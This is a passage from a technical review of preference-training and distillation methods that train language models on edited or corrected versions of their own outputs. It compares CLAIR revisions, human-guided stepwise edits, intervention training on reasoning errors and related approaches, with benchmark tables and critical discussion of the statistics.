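| SFT | 0.95 (−1.63) | 2.45 (0.49) | 2.70 (0.92) | 5.05 (2.73) |
| DPO | 0.55 (−1.68) | −5.00 (−6.94) | 5.05 (2.77) | −3.10 (−4.40) |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 (0.79) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 4.65 (2.92) | 2.25 (0.50) |
| APO-zero | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.70 (−2.72) | 5.95 (4.39) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
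| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | −6.50 (−12.51) | −1.20 (−3.61) | 1.65 (0.16) |

The best result, a gain of 7.65 points, came from training on revisions with APO-zero and closed 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. On the June questions, training on independent answers made the model worse with every contrastive objective, even at each objective's best checkpoint. Revisions did better than independent answers in seven of the eight contrastive comparisons, the exception being APO-down on the August questions. With SFT, independent answers did better on both sets of questions.

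The headline figure of 7.65 overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same questions used for the reported scores. The 18 scores behind it have a standard deviation of 1.98 points. If the checkpoints were equally good and differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, at around 6.5 points. Revisions with APO-zero still come first on averages, which are a fairer basis for comparison, leading the best result for independent answers by 2.4 points in June and 1.7 in August. Each combination had only one training run, so it is unknown how much these figures would change with a different random seed.

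Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 34.3 to 49.2 per cent. Training on revised answers probably didn't teach the model enough new facts to explain this rise, so part of it may come from a change in how the model presents facts it already knew. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, the score fell from 43.7 to 39.0. It also fell for the best models from the other three datasets, and fell furthest, to 34.6, after SFT on independent answers.

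The ranking was different on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers that uses a language model to compare a system's answers with a baseline's and adjusts the win rate for length. Training on judged pairs of Llama's own unedited answers produced the largest gain, 7.63 points. SFT on independent answers gained 6.99 points, and training on revisions with APO-zero gained 5.08.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and was practical to run on every checkpoint. They also doubt the 6.99 result, since that model's answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average, and the length adjustment becomes unreliable when a model nearly always writes more than the baseline. This concern hardly applies to the judged pairs, which lengthened answers by 386 characters, compared with 520 for revisions. For conversational answers, then, having a judge compare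 two samples from the model may work at least as well as having an editor revise one.

### Why the independent answers did worse

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the revisions' advantage to the small contrast between an answer and its revision, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences for a contrastive objective to pick up. But the revisions may simply have been better answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and much less on that of the rejected ones. GPT-4-turbo was also told to reason about each answer before revising it, whereas it wrote the independent answers from the prompt alone. The SFT results count against this explanation. SFT uses only the preferred responses, and the independent answers produced the better model on both versions of MixEval-Hard and on AlpacaEval, so they seem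 to have been at least as good to imitate. However, SFT on the revisions made the model's answers 6,108 characters longer on average, so that run may have gone wrong for some other reason.

The amount of change is also a weak explanation. Two answers Llama wrote to the same prompt differed by 1,258 characters on average, while an answer and its revision differed by 1,108, so a "minimal" revision was only 12 per cent closer to the original than a fresh attempt by the same model. Shared vocabulary doesn't predict the results either. The responses in UltraFeedback's judged pairs shared 18 per cent of their tokens, while Llama's answers and GPT-4-turbo's independent ones shared 24 per cent. Yet DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs raised the best June score by 1.10 points, and DPO on the independent answers lowered it by 5.00.

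The way the independent pairs were labeled may matter more. GPT-4-turbo wrote every preferred response, Llama wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked which was better. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses therefore predicts the label, so the model being trained can reduce its loss by imitating GPT-4-turbo without giving better answers.

*DCRM* includes an experiment that holds the texts fixed and changes only the labels. Huang and Goyal took one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each prompt. In one version of the dataset, Gemma's answer was always labelled the better one. In the other, the labels came from a reward model, which scored Gemma's answer higher about 70 per cent of the time. Both versions have the same average edit distance. DPO on the first version lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 14.2 to 10.3 per cent,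 and DPO on the second raised it to 20.0 per cent. The two models' answers also differed in style, with Gemma using more emojis, for example, and such differences showed up in the trained models' output.

The damage didn't extend to Arena-Hard, where the same small model improved from 10.9 to 14.9 with fixed labels, slightly more than with the reward model's labels. Huang and Goyal also found that datasets with a larger average edit distance tended to produce smaller gains on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of −0.51. None of their datasets contained revisions, and those with the largest distances also mixed two writers, so the correlation can't show whether the smaller gains came from edit distance or from mixing writers.

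Pairing a model's own response with one from another source isn't always harmful. *AIR* (2025) recommends pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response. The Stronger Preferred dataset does this too, but *AIR* also recommends selecting pairs by score, so that both responses are good and the preferred one scores moderately higher. Selecting GPT-4-turbo's independent answers in a similar way might have prevented some of the harm, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test this.

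An example from safety training suggests that distance from the model's own way of writing matters too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a small model to refuse unsafe requests. When people wrote the preferred refusals, which were very unlikely under the model, it refused too often and lost other abilities. These problems went away when the model wrote the preferred refusals itself, guided by a system prompt. The model's refusals weren't edits, so revising a response may be just one way to get preferred text that the model could have written.

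CLAIR still leaves a difference between writers, since GPT-4-turbo made all the changes. But each revision keeps much of Llama's text, so fewer of GPT-4-turbo's habits can predict the preference label. Separating this effect from the effect of how much text changed would require revisions of several sizes by the same editor, an experiment D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest for future work.

### From marked passages to a chain of edits

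CH-Wang and colleagues wanted human feedback without having people write the corrections. Annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in a model's response, and the same model then revised it.

The task was to answer difficult questions using a document. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words why they liked or disliked passages. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, including factual errors, wordiness and a lack of depth.

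Four new annotators then read pairs of answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. They highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages, or roughly 80 words per passage, so fixing one could mean rewriting a paragraph.

Llama received the answer, the document and all of one annotator's feedback on that answer, and fixed the disliked passages one at a time from beginning to end. Writing *a*⁰ for the original, this produces a chain

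$$a^0 \rightarrow a^1 \rightarrow a^2 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow a^*$$

in which each version repairs one more passage and *a*\* is the cumulative rewrite. Llama could also change the text around a marked passage if the repair required it. The researchers used edit distance to check that each step was a single local change, and regenerated chains that failed. They ended up with 277 chains and 1,303 steps.

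The final versions can still closely resemble the originals. In one example, Llama analyses what a disappointed customer expected from a nacho restaurant. The rewrite keeps the numbered points in order, expands the one about toppings and drops an introductory sentence. Nobody in the study wrote a replacement answer from scratch, so the paper's "full rewrites" are cumulative rewrites, not independent gold responses.

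Marking the passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full procedure, 9 per cent more than the 419 seconds they spent when they only chose the better one. Most of that time presumably went into reading the question and two long answers, which both tasks require. The full procedure yields about 10.4 preference pairs, the comparison itself plus 4.7 edits to each answer. It is therefore more than nine times faster per preference pair, although CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. Ten pairs built from two answers share most of their text, and a model probably learns less from them than from ten pairs on different questions.

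To measure agreement, all four annotators worked on the same 100 items. Their choices between two answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators weren't necessarily contradicting one another, since nobody had to mark every fault. They suggest that an annotator might accept someone else's marks if asked, but they didn't test this. An edit in this dataset shows where one annotator saw a fault, and another might have marked a different paragraph.

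### Single edits against cumulative rewrites

The researchers built several sets of preference pairs from this feedback. "First edits" pair the original *a*⁰ with *a*¹, in which only the first disliked passage has changed. "Cumulative rewrites" pair *a*⁰ with *a*\*. "Stepwise edits" pair each version with the next, which gives 1,303 pairs, and a downsampled set keeps 277 of them to match the size of the other sets. Ordinary A/B pairs consist of two of Llama's answers and an annotator's choice between them.

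Before preference training on any of the edited pairs, the researchers ran SFT on the cumulative rewrites. They skipped this stage for the A/B pairs, for which no rewrites would exist. They tried DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down on each set and kept whichever did best on validation data.

Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models on 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts. These comparisons gave each model an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

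| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on cumulative rewrites only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Cumulative rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, downsampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Among human judges, the model trained on the full set of stepwise edits led the model trained on A/B pairs by 169 points, a win rate of about 73 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the lead is barely significant. With seven models and 263 comparisons, each pair of models was compared only about a dozen times. The automatic judge's comparisons gave a larger gap, with an interval of 207 to 291 points. The A/B model had no SFT stage, but that can't easily explain its low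 rating, because SFT alone had no visible effect.

The paper's abstract states that stepwise edits, made by breaking a rewrite into steps, outperform full rewrites, but the evidence is weak. Their 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of the time, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the text that it isn't statistically significant. When both methods used the same number of pairs, stepwise edits led by 8 points with human judges but trailed by 15 with the automatic judge.

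The model trained on first edits did worse than either of the others. Human judges rated it 109 points below the best model, though the interval for this gap includes zero. The automatic judge rated it 194 points below, with an interval of 147 to 232, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

Each pair in the downsampled stepwise set contains just one edit, yet the model trained on it did about as well as the one trained on cumulative rewrites. This suggests that single edits can be enough to train on. The first-edit pairs also contain one edit each, but one difference is that they always repair the earliest marked passage, while the stepwise pairs include repairs throughout the answer.

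The preferred responses differ in quality as well. After a first edit, an answer still has all its other marked faults, 3.7 on average. The preferred response in a pair from later in the chain already has several earlier faults fixed. If the quality of preferred responses matters as much as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests, this difference alone could put first edits at a disadvantage.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest, based on the downsampled result, that annotators might need to mark only one passage per answer. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the later pairs depend on repairs to other passages that the annotator marked. If annotators marked only one passage per answer, the pairs would resemble the first edits, except that the passage could come from anywhere in the answer.

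### Format, amount of change and training objective

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on a newer or larger model. Both studies used 8-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would improve the strongest models. The closest work to a replication is *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026), which found that minimal edits worked better than larger rewrites and reference solutions on Qwen3-8B, but only in school mathematics.

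Both studies support pairing a model's response with a corrected version of it, whether a stronger model makes the corrections or the model corrects itself with human guidance. Only D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared this format with independent gold responses, and their finding applies only to contrastive training. Their judged pairs of the model's own answers were also much more competitive than CH-Wang and colleagues' A/B pairs. The amount of data could explain this difference. A single judgement between two long answers gives little information about what to change, but that may matter less with 32,000 pairs than with 277.

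Neither study shows that smaller corrections are better. Many of CLAIR's revisions are closer to cumulative rewrites than to targeted edits. CH-Wang and colleagues did vary the amount of change, and the pairs with the most change per response did as well as any set of the same size. In all the successful sets, the corrections cover many kinds of fault in many places, and the preferred response still builds on the model's own answer.

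The choice of objective affected the results about as much as the choice of format. SFT on corrected responses added little in either study, though CH-Wang and colleagues had only 277 examples. DPO also worked poorly on edited pairs. On the June questions, training on CLAIR's revisions gained 0.55 points with DPO and 7.65 with APO-zero. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on stepwise edits could collapse, and they cite likelihood displacement as a known cause of such failures.

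Better objectives for edited pairs exist, but the two studies had different results. APO-zero worked best for CLAIR's revisions and APO-down worked worst, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues found that APO-down did best on validation data for all their edited pairs. This may be partly because the editors differed. APO-zero suits corrections by a stronger model like GPT-4-turbo, but CH-Wang and colleagues used the model being trained as the editor, and most of its stepwise edits left known faults in place. They add that a half-edited answer can be inconsistent in style, so it may be right for training to lower its probability. That reasoning fits the intermediate versions better than the cumulative rewrites, which they describe as often better than anything the model writes directly.

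A test with only one objective can therefore give a misleading ranking of formats. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' data, independent answers work better than revisions for SFT but worse for DPO. Misra and colleagues prove that learning from edits through SFT and through preferences has different trade-offs, which depend on the user, the data and the model. They therefore train several models on the same edits, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with both losses combined. Once the models are in use, an algorithm gradually favours the one whose responses need the least editing, while still trying the others occasionally. In two writing tasks with simulated users, this did better than relying on a single type of feedback.

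## Correcting one step of reasoning versus training on a full solution

When a model reasons at length, one bad inference can make a solution fail even if most of its steps are correct. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on olympiad-level mathematics, where its attempts averaged nearly 7,000 tokens. In more than 60 per cent of the failed attempts, the first error came after the fiftieth step. GRPO's uniform penalty is especially wasteful here because it also discourages the many correct steps.

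A reference solution doesn't contain the error, but it may be very different from anything the model would write. Published solutions tend to be short and polished, without the false starts and double-checking that fill a model's own reasoning, and they may use a different method. A model trained on one has to change how it writes from the first line, even if it was missing only one idea.

On the hardest problems, the model can't learn from its own successes either, because it has none. At the start of Yang and colleagues' training, the model failed every attempt at more than 80 per cent of problems. When that happens, GRPO has no successful attempt to compare the failures with, so the model learns nothing from the problem. New information then has to come from elsewhere, usually a reference solution. Developers can train the model on that solution directly or use it to repair what the model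 wrote.

### Replacing the first wrong step

In Yang and colleagues' method, Intervention Training, the model checks one of its own failed attempts against the reference solution. It receives the problem, the solution and the attempt, split into numbered steps, and looks for the first critical error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference from which the attempt never recovers. It then writes one replacement step, the intervention, as if it were still working on the problem. The researchers told the model not to give away the answer and discarded the few interventions that did.

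An intervention is usually under 200 tokens. It works like a targeted edit, except that everything after the edit is thrown away and the model continues from there. Later errors often follow from the first one, so they may not need separate corrections.

The researchers tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. The table shows the results of new attempts from different starting points.

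| Starting point | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.098% | 40 |
| Steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Steps before the error, plus the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| Steps before the error, plus an intervention | 1.56% | 80 |
| Same, with the intervention written by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |
| Same, with the model's own intervention but no reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

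Deleting the error alone made almost no difference, so the benefit comes from the replacement. Starting again from just the problem solved a few more problems than continuing from the correct steps, because steps can be correct and still lead the model towards the same mistake. Interventions raised the success rate a great deal in relative terms, but over 98 per cent of attempts still failed.

The table's two measures are inconsistent if each problem was attempted 32 times, as the paper states. Solving 29 of the 334 problems even once would require a success rate of at least 0.27 per cent, but the reported rate is 0.071 per cent. The figures would be consistent with 128 attempts per problem. The discrepancy matters little when comparing 29 with 80 solved problems, provided that each row used the same number of attempts.

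Researchers can also show the model the opening of a reference solution as a hint. On 176 problems that the model had failed to solve even with hints, it solved 18 by continuing from an intervention and 11 when given a hint along with the correct steps. This comparison is biased towards interventions because hints had already failed on these problems. The model solved 25 with both, so hints and interventions seem to help in partly different ways.

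### Which part of the corrected attempt to train on

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the interventions with SFT so that it might make similar corrections without a reference solution. They started with about 4,000 hard problems and kept the 1,076 where an intervention led to at least one success in 32 attempts. The model hadn't produced a correction that worked for nearly three-quarters of the problems.

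If the steps of an attempt are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the first wrong step is $s_k$ and the intervention is $\tilde{s}_k$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t<k} \log \pi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi(\tilde{s}_k \mid x, s_{<k})$$

The loss sums over the prefix, which is the correct part of the original attempt, and leaves out the suffix, which the model wrote after the intervention. The researchers chose this version after comparing several on 235 problems.

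| Training text | Problems solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and intervention | 202 | 7.71% |
| Same, including interventions that never led to a success | 196 | 5.06% |
| Intervention without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, intervention and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

Training on the prefix, the steps before the correction, helps because the correction only makes sense after those steps. If training doesn't reinforce them, the model may start differently and make another mistake, to which the correction doesn't apply. FIGA, which also trains on edits, did better with no weight on the words the edits left unchanged, but its answers were ordinary chatbot responses, which depend less on a long chain of earlier steps.

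More surprisingly, including the suffix nearly halved the number of problems solved, even though the suffix is correct and the model wrote it. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a complete solution narrows the range of continuations the model will explore. That range matters more than one finished answer when the model is about to enter reinforcement learning.

### Interventions against full solutions

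The main comparison applied different kinds of SFT to the same starting model, followed by 400 steps of GRPO. One version trained on the reference solutions, which are independent gold responses written mostly by people, with the rest from Gemini. Another trained on whole-solution rewrites, which the model wrote given its failed attempt and the reference solution. These are close to cumulative rewrites.

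The table gives accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The first two columns of scores are for single attempts, and the next two give the chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
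| Reference solutions first | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Whole-solution rewrites first | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Interventions first | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

Even after reinforcement learning, the model trained on reference solutions scored below the one with no training at all. Training on the rewrites did less harm and produced the best score on AMO-Bench by a narrow margin, but on average it was still worse than skipping supervised fine-tuning.

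Interventions beat plain reinforcement learning by a modest 3 points. The paper reports a gap of 5.5 points, but its average also includes the reward on the training problems. On IMO-AnswerBench the lead is 2.2 points on 40 problems, or less than one extra problem solved. Full solutions did so badly here partly because the base model was already strong at mathematics for its size and the SFT set was small. A weaker model might gain more from them.

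### Scoring an attempt as an editor would

The editing teacher in Ye and colleagues' geometry method scores a wrong answer without rewriting it. It is a frozen model that sees the answer, a text description of the diagram and a reference solution. For each token, the method computes

$$k_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x_{\text{edit}}, y_{<t})$$

where π is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $x_{\text{edit}}$ is everything the teacher has been given. Suppose the student gave "seconds" in the sunlight answer a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02. Then $k_t$ is log 30, or about 3.4. For a correct word with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, it is about −0.1.

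Training keeps only the set *M* of tokens with a positive $k_t$, which the researchers call the corrective mask:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|M|} \sum_{t \in M} k_t$$

The GRPO term applies only to correct answers and the other term only to wrong ones. Dividing by the size of *M* prevents the correction from becoming weaker when the mask keeps few tokens.

In one example, the student mistakes the hypotenuse of a triangle for one of the other sides. A teacher given the diagram's description but no instruction to edit disfavoured 224 of the answer's 515 tokens, including many in correct passages. The editing teacher's mask marked a position in the phrase containing the mistake, but missed some places where the student repeated the misreading.

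To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, Ye and colleagues replaced the mask with a random one that kept the same share of tokens, about 2 per cent. The student's predictions became increasingly random and its accuracy collapsed, just as when they used no mask. Ye and colleagues explain that the teacher, which has seen the answer and been told to preserve it, gives most tokens a very high probability because it can copy them. These scores outweigh the few that carry a correction.

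The formula suggests a related reason. Because the teacher's score is fixed during an update, the loss as written lowers the log-probability of every selected token with equal weight, and the teacher affects only which tokens are selected. A random selection consists mostly of correct tokens, so training on it steadily makes them less likely. The real mask drops a token once the student gives it no more probability than the teacher does, which limits the decrease much as FIGA's threshold does.

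Training also failed without the reward for correct answers, but in the opposite way. The student's predictions became too uniform, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

### Results at two model sizes

The closest comparison is with a teacher model that is given the diagram's description and scores every token. The table shows percentages for a 2-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and for an 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

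| Measure | 2B: untrained | 2B: every token | 2B: minimal edit | 8B: untrained | 8B: every token | 8B: minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K, one attempt | 32.1 | 48.7 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Geometry3K, eight attempts | 54.0 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 89.9 |
| MathVerse | 37.8 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Geoperception | 17.9 | 32.0 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
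| Facts recalled when describing a diagram | 56.7 | 74.2 | 63.3 | 68.7 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

At both student sizes, the minimal-edit method did better on MathVerse, a separate test of mathematics with diagrams, and on Geoperception, which tests simple geometric relationships. Scoring every token was much better for describing diagrams, by 11 points for the smaller student and 15 for the larger. This makes sense because a complete description needs details that may have nothing to do with the error in a particular solution. For the larger student, scoring every token was also slightly better on single attempts at Geometry3K.

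The advantage on Geometry3K depends on careful tuning of λ. The method reached 55.4 per cent with λ set to 0.01. At the four other values the researchers tried, the smaller student reached between 36.6 and 44.2 per cent, below the 48.7 per cent from scoring every token.

A large teacher turned out to matter less. When a frozen copy of the student did the scoring, the smaller student reached 49.8 per cent on Geometry3K and the larger one reached 69.3 per cent. Finding the fault in an answer is easier than solving the problem, especially when a solution is available. This difference also lets Yang and colleagues' model correct itself.

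### Training from the first error onwards

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation: Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, examined where the training signal in Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method is strongest. On three sets of science questions, the predictions of a model with a successful solution in its prompt differed more from the valid reasoning before the first error than from the sentence containing the error. Much of the training signal therefore pushed the model being trained to rephrase steps that were already right.

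Their alternative, ROSD, has the model compare a failed attempt with its shortest correct attempt at the same problem, write a short diagnosis, and quote the first wrong sentence. The model then re-scores the failed attempt with the diagnosis in its prompt instead of the full solution, and training ignores everything before the quoted sentence. If a program can't find the quotation in the failed attempt, training uses the whole attempt.

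The table gives average accuracy on four science subjects and a tool-use task.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| Hübotter and colleagues' method | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| ROSD | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |
| ROSD on the whole response | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| ROSD with a full solution in place of the diagnosis | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |

Both parts of ROSD help, but for all three models, replacing the diagnosis with a full solution hurt performance more than training on the whole response did. The diagnosis therefore seems to matter more than where in the response training starts. ROSD also stayed stable over long runs in which the older method's accuracy fell sharply, although ROSD leads by only about a point on Qwen3-8B.

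*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCoRe, a method that corrects the earliest error in tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. Ye and colleagues cite it as Correction2Mastery. The student model first learns the basics from full demonstrations by a 72-billion-parameter teacher, on a fifth of the data. It then attempts new tasks alone. When it fails, the teacher replaces the earliest wrong step and the student continues from there, with up to five corrections per task. If the student then succeeds, that is evidence that the corrections were sound. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, which took about 800 tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search tasks.

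Lyu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer such corrections. Suppose a task has *H* steps and the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability at most ε at each one. The bounds on its expected number of extra mistakes are

$$\underbrace{\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon}_{\text{full demonstrations}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{H\varepsilon}_{\text{first-error corrections}}$$

With 20 steps and an ε of 0.01, the two bounds come to 1.9 and 0.2. The first is larger because, in the worst case, a student trained only on demonstrations gets every step wrong after its first mistake. But ε is measured in different situations for each bound. The bound for corrections assumes that the student is already accurate in the situations its own steps lead to, which is most of what the training is supposed to achieve. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the result as conditional.

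A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.0 on eight mathematics and factual benchmarks after training on full demonstrations alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected attempts raised the average to 46.1 with only about 60 per cent of the data. The rest was reserved for reinforcement learning that starts just before an earlier error and gives partial credit for reproducing the teacher's fix. This stage raised the average to 52.3, compared with 48.2 for demonstrations followed by GRPO and 51.1 for the teacher.

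Lyu and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, included the student's continuation in the SFT data, and the student still improved. They didn't test leaving the continuation out, so the two results don't contradict each other. In tool use, a continuation also shows the student how to act on what a search or program returns, so it may be more useful than the end of a mathematical argument.

### Closeness to the model's own text

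Yang and colleagues suggest that they got these results because attempts corrected with interventions remain close to what the model would write anyway. They measured how likely the starting model was to produce each kind of training text. Attempts with interventions were the most likely, followed by whole-solution rewrites, text from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and reference solutions. Performance after SFT closely followed this order. Training on unlikely text also made the model's predictions more random, which is a poor start for reinforcement learning because too many of the model's attempts then become unfocused.

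Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and the texts also differ in length, authorship and completeness. Corrected attempts would score well on this measure whatever the intervention contained, because the model wrote most of their tokens. Closeness isn't enough, since the suffix did damage even though the model had written it.

A better test would compare different corrections of the same error. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, have a teacher write several corrections, discard those with wrong answers, and choose the one with the highest score on

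$$\text{BPR} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i=1}^{|W|} \log \pi(c_i \mid x, p, c_{<i})$$

where *p* is the correct prefix, *c* is the teacher's continuation and *W* is its first eight sentences. The score ignores the prefix, which the student wrote, and the later steps, which become easy to predict once the argument is back on course. It therefore measures closeness where the student has to do something new. Their experiments favoured this short window over the whole continuation.

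Zhu and colleagues also choose the format of the correction according to how the student fails. If the student gets a problem wrong less than 60 per cent of the time, the teacher keeps the correct steps and makes a minimal fix. If it fails more often and gives scattered answers, the teacher writes a full structured solution, because the student seems to have no method worth repairing. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that misconception from several angles. The complete system had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for both students they trained.

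Closeness may also protect a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and measured the effect on others. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic puzzle through SFT on a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing. On instruction-following, SFT gained more than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but also lost more on other tasks (27.8 against 3.4).

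They explain the difference through Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With π\* as the ideal model for the task, SFT and reinforcement learning reduce it in opposite directions:

$$\text{SFT: } \sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The SFT sum counts the target's responses, so training raises their probability no matter which other responses lose it. The reinforcement learning sum counts the model's own responses, so training mainly shifts probability among responses it already writes. In a simulation with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, SFT eroded the old peak, while reinforcement learning left it almost intact. When the model started with a single peak, SFT eroded the old knowledge less than reinforcement learning did. Chen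 and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the case with several peaks.

On-policy data seems to explain the low forgetting, because removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most tests, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused just as little forgetting. But the data had to stay current, since SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers before each pass through the data largely prevented it. Chen and colleagues also found that a model's distance from its starting point didn't always predict forgetting, contrary to Shenfeld and colleagues' 2025 hypothesis.

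In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found a similar contrast in multilingual training. SFT on translated text lowered a language's benchmark scores by up to 11.3 points, while DPO on pairs of the model's own responses never lowered them by more than 1.3. But SFT on the model's own best responses also lowered the smaller model's Italian scores by more than 10 points. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of the DPO runs, so the source of the text is only one possible reason for the difference.

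This evidence supports Ye and colleagues' method more directly than Intervention Training, because their student writes new answers throughout training. For Intervention Training, Yang and colleagues collect interventions once, from the starting model, and SFT on that kind of data didn't prevent forgetting in Chen and colleagues' tests. The reinforcement learning that follows does use current attempts, but Yang and colleagues test only on mathematics, so their results wouldn't show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

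Staying as close as possible to what the student writes can also give worse results. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, trained agents in four environments, such as a simulated shop, with a teacher that had extra guidance. They separately varied whether the student or the teacher produced the task history and which of them wrote the current action. The student's history with a teacher's action had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings. When the student wrote both and the teacher only scored the tokens, the success rate was the lowest of the four combinations in every setting. For Qwen3-8B in the shop, these two combinations succeeded 73.3 and 58.9 per cent of the time, respectively.

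Gao and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the student's histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with under 20 per cent of the teacher's, so the student's histories gave the teacher far more to correct. But the teacher often couldn't correct an action that the student had begun badly. When the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's chosen operation, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80 to 56 per cent for Qwen3-8B. This favours corrections like Yang and colleagues' interventions, which keep the model's earlier steps but replace the whole faulty step. Adding a modest amount of fully student-written text to a mixture still helped, particularly late in training.

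### Gold solutions as the raw material for edits

Both main methods in this area depend on reference solutions, even though the student never imitates them. Without a reference solution, Yang and colleagues' model could still propose interventions, but the success rate of new attempts fell from 1.56 to 0.17 per cent. It solved 47 of the 334 problems, 7 more than it had from the problem alone. For Ye and colleagues' smaller student, removing the reference solution from the teacher's input lowered accuracy on Geometry3K from 55.4 to 47.1 per cent. That is still well above the untrained student's 32.1 per cent, partly because the teacher still had its description of the diagram.

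Reference solutions may therefore still be needed for checking a model's reasoning, even though SFT on them gave poor results. A fair estimate of the resources these edits require has to include the solution as well as the correction, whereas CLAIR's revisions needed no reference because a much stronger model wrote them.

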